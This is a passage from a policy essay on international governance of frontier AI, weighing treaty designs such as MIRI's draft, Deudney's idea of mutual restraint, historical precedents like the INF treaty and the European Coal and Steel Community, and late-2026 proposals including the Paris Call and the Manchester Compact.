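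A second inspector would add less protection if both inspectors relied on AI tools with the same faults. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing inspectors. The choice affects whether governments will accept the system and how much secret information they put at risk, but governments also need to be confident that others are complying. The MIRI draft tries to protect secrets by forbidding inspectors to take data or storage devices away.

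The United States and China would also be the only initial members of the treaty's Executive Council. Both would have to agree to new policies, and either could veto decisions by the technical staff. This would protect the two powers from each other but do little to protect anyone else if the two acted together. A third inspector, chosen by the other members, would reduce that risk but slow approvals further.

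Expiry dates can stop emergency powers from becoming permanent. In the draft, the head of the technical staff can immediately tighten limits or widen the list of restricted research in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The basic ban stays in force, so deadlock cannot end it. However, if a discovery suddenly made the old limit unsafe, a single veto would restore that limit after thirty days.

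A right to withdraw is less useful to a rule-breaker if members must give long notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A notice period protects the other members only if it is longer than the forbidden project would take, and a country that already had the chips and researchers might need only months. Governments could set a longer notice period and keep a departing member's chips under seal until it ended. But if the authority had been captured, it would then hold the chips of any country trying to escape from it.

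Looser methods would suit less dangerous subjects. Members could apply to depart from a rule, as Romano proposes for banks, or agree to renegotiate the whole arrangement after a fixed period, as Forethought suggests for its coalition. Cihon and colleagues describe a proposal to split the rules on military AI into separate treaties on testing, liability and use, so that a great power unwilling to accept them all might still join some. They also warn that the public failure of one prominent global body could discredit better plans later. With separate treaties, one failure would do less damage to the others.

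### Deudney's theory of mutual restraint

The political theorist Daniel Deudney gives a general account of such designs in *Bounding Power* (2007). Scholars of international relations usually contrast anarchy, where no authority stands above states, with hierarchy, where one does. Deudney adds a third arrangement, "negarchy", in which the members of a union bind one another so that none can dominate or freely attack the others.

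Deudney thinks technology largely determines how big such a union needs to be. Where armies are slow and weak, neighbouring governments can be fairly safe without a common authority. The more damage governments can do to one another, and the faster they can do it, the more dangerous anarchy becomes. Nuclear missiles made it dangerous for the whole world. But he thinks a world state with sole control of the weapons would be dangerous too, so he favours binding limits on everyone's weapons. He also argues that nuclear weapons threaten freedom at home, because they leave one leader to make the most important decision in minutes.

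His main historical example is the United States between its founding and the Civil War. The states had their own militias and the federal army was small, so neither level of government could easily crush the other, yet the states did not have to prepare constantly for war among themselves. But the union protected slavery for more than seventy years, and it broke down when eleven states tried to leave and the rest stopped them by force. Its members also shared a language and courts, and an ocean separated them from Europe's great powers.

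A nearer precedent for AI is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles. For 13 years each side kept inspectors at the gates of a missile plant on the other's territory, and no world authority oversaw the arrangement. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking the treaty. The two sides were roughly equal when they signed, and each had missiles that the other wanted gone. A country with a large lead in AI might see much less reason to accept foreign inspectors.

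### Whether a narrow authority stays narrow

Critics of common rules fear that an authority given a few tasks will find reasons to take on more. In 1951 six countries founded the European Coal and Steel Community under a treaty limited to fifty years. The treaty expired in 2002, but by then the members had transferred the community's work to the European Union, which had a parliament, a powerful court and a currency. The expiry date did not prevent this expansion. However, the founders had openly described the community as a first step towards a European federation, governments agreed to each expansion by treaty, and Britain was able to leave in 2020.

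The Security Council expanded its own role much faster. It had mostly dealt with particular conflicts, but within three weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered every country to make financing terrorism a crime. Its fifteen member governments were now making general law for the whole world, and few objected at the time. A frightening AI accident could lead an AI authority to expand its role in a similar way.

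Other bodies have stayed limited or lost power. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement for wider inspections, but each country had to accept it separately, and the agency still has no police force. In December 2019 the United States stopped the World Trade Organization's appeal court from working by blocking the appointment of new judges.

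A few examples cannot prove a pattern, but these bodies all depended on member governments for money and enforcement. An AI authority would depend on them less if it had its own tax, police or advanced AI. It would be easier to restrain if it had none of these, but without advanced AI it might not understand the systems it inspected. MIRI's draft mostly relies on the members' own intelligence agencies and police, which keeps the central staff weak but gives the agencies of the two strongest members more to do.

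The authority's task can also grow. The draft treaty would have to cover more chips or more research whenever algorithms improved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that methods for training one model across scattered computers could also make checking compliance much harder. An authority that began by overseeing a few hundred data centres could end up overseeing ordinary offices and universities, even if no one in charge wanted more power. Members could require a new vote for each extension, but if the danger were real, refusing one would leave the original limit useless.

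### Proposals in late 2026

MIRI's treaty would come closest to one binding global regime for AI, with two states in charge. It would put export controls on countries that did not join, and its members could use sanctions or stronger measures to disrupt forbidden projects. The treaty is still a draft, and MIRI's researchers wrote in 2025 that the political will for it did not yet exist.

Guterres made a milder proposal at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, when he called on governments to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants governments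 to develop it within a year.

The framework could become a set of common minimum rules. But Guterres has not specified which rules would bind governments or what would happen to a government that broke them, so it could also end up as voluntary guidance. He has himself criticised purely voluntary restraint, saying in September that isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to negotiate. Chesterman writes that when governments discussed AI at a UN summit in 2024, they did not want to create an ambitious new institution, let alone fund one.

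Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes its four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks; and AI should serve good purposes and be kept from people who would misuse it. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

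The principle that humans must keep control of AI fits the matching rule well, because losing control could harm everyone permanently. The aim that AI should be a force for good is much broader, and countries could reasonably pursue it in different ways. As of early December, G20 members have not agreed to the compact. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so any compact would probably start as a set of voluntary pledges. The G20's advantage is that it includes both the United States and China.

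The Paris Call of 9 November already has signatories, but it leaves nearly all power with national governments, so for now it is closest to an arrangement of many jurisdictions with no binding common rules. In its text, published as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signatories promise to follow strict safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format, which would make it easier for countries to learn from one another.

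The Dutch government lists nine states and nine companies as signatories of the Paris Call, and by 23 November President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the original signatories. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks means of enforcement, as Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

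Macron has suggested strengthening an international agreement without a world authority by making access to markets conditional on accepting the agreement's principles. Companies would then have a reason to comply even if their own governments had not signed. But the largest markets would in effect write the rules, and an error in them could spread through trade as EU rules do now.

At the summit in Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that a government buying AI should be able to cut off its own access to the model in an emergency, and that this should be "a condition of the sale". This would let a country protect itself from a faulty or tampered model without anyone else's permission, but it would not stop a dangerous model running abroad. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and could not easily force a large company to accept the condition. If dozens of small countries put the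 same clause in their contracts, they would have more bargaining power, and each would still decide when to cut off its access.
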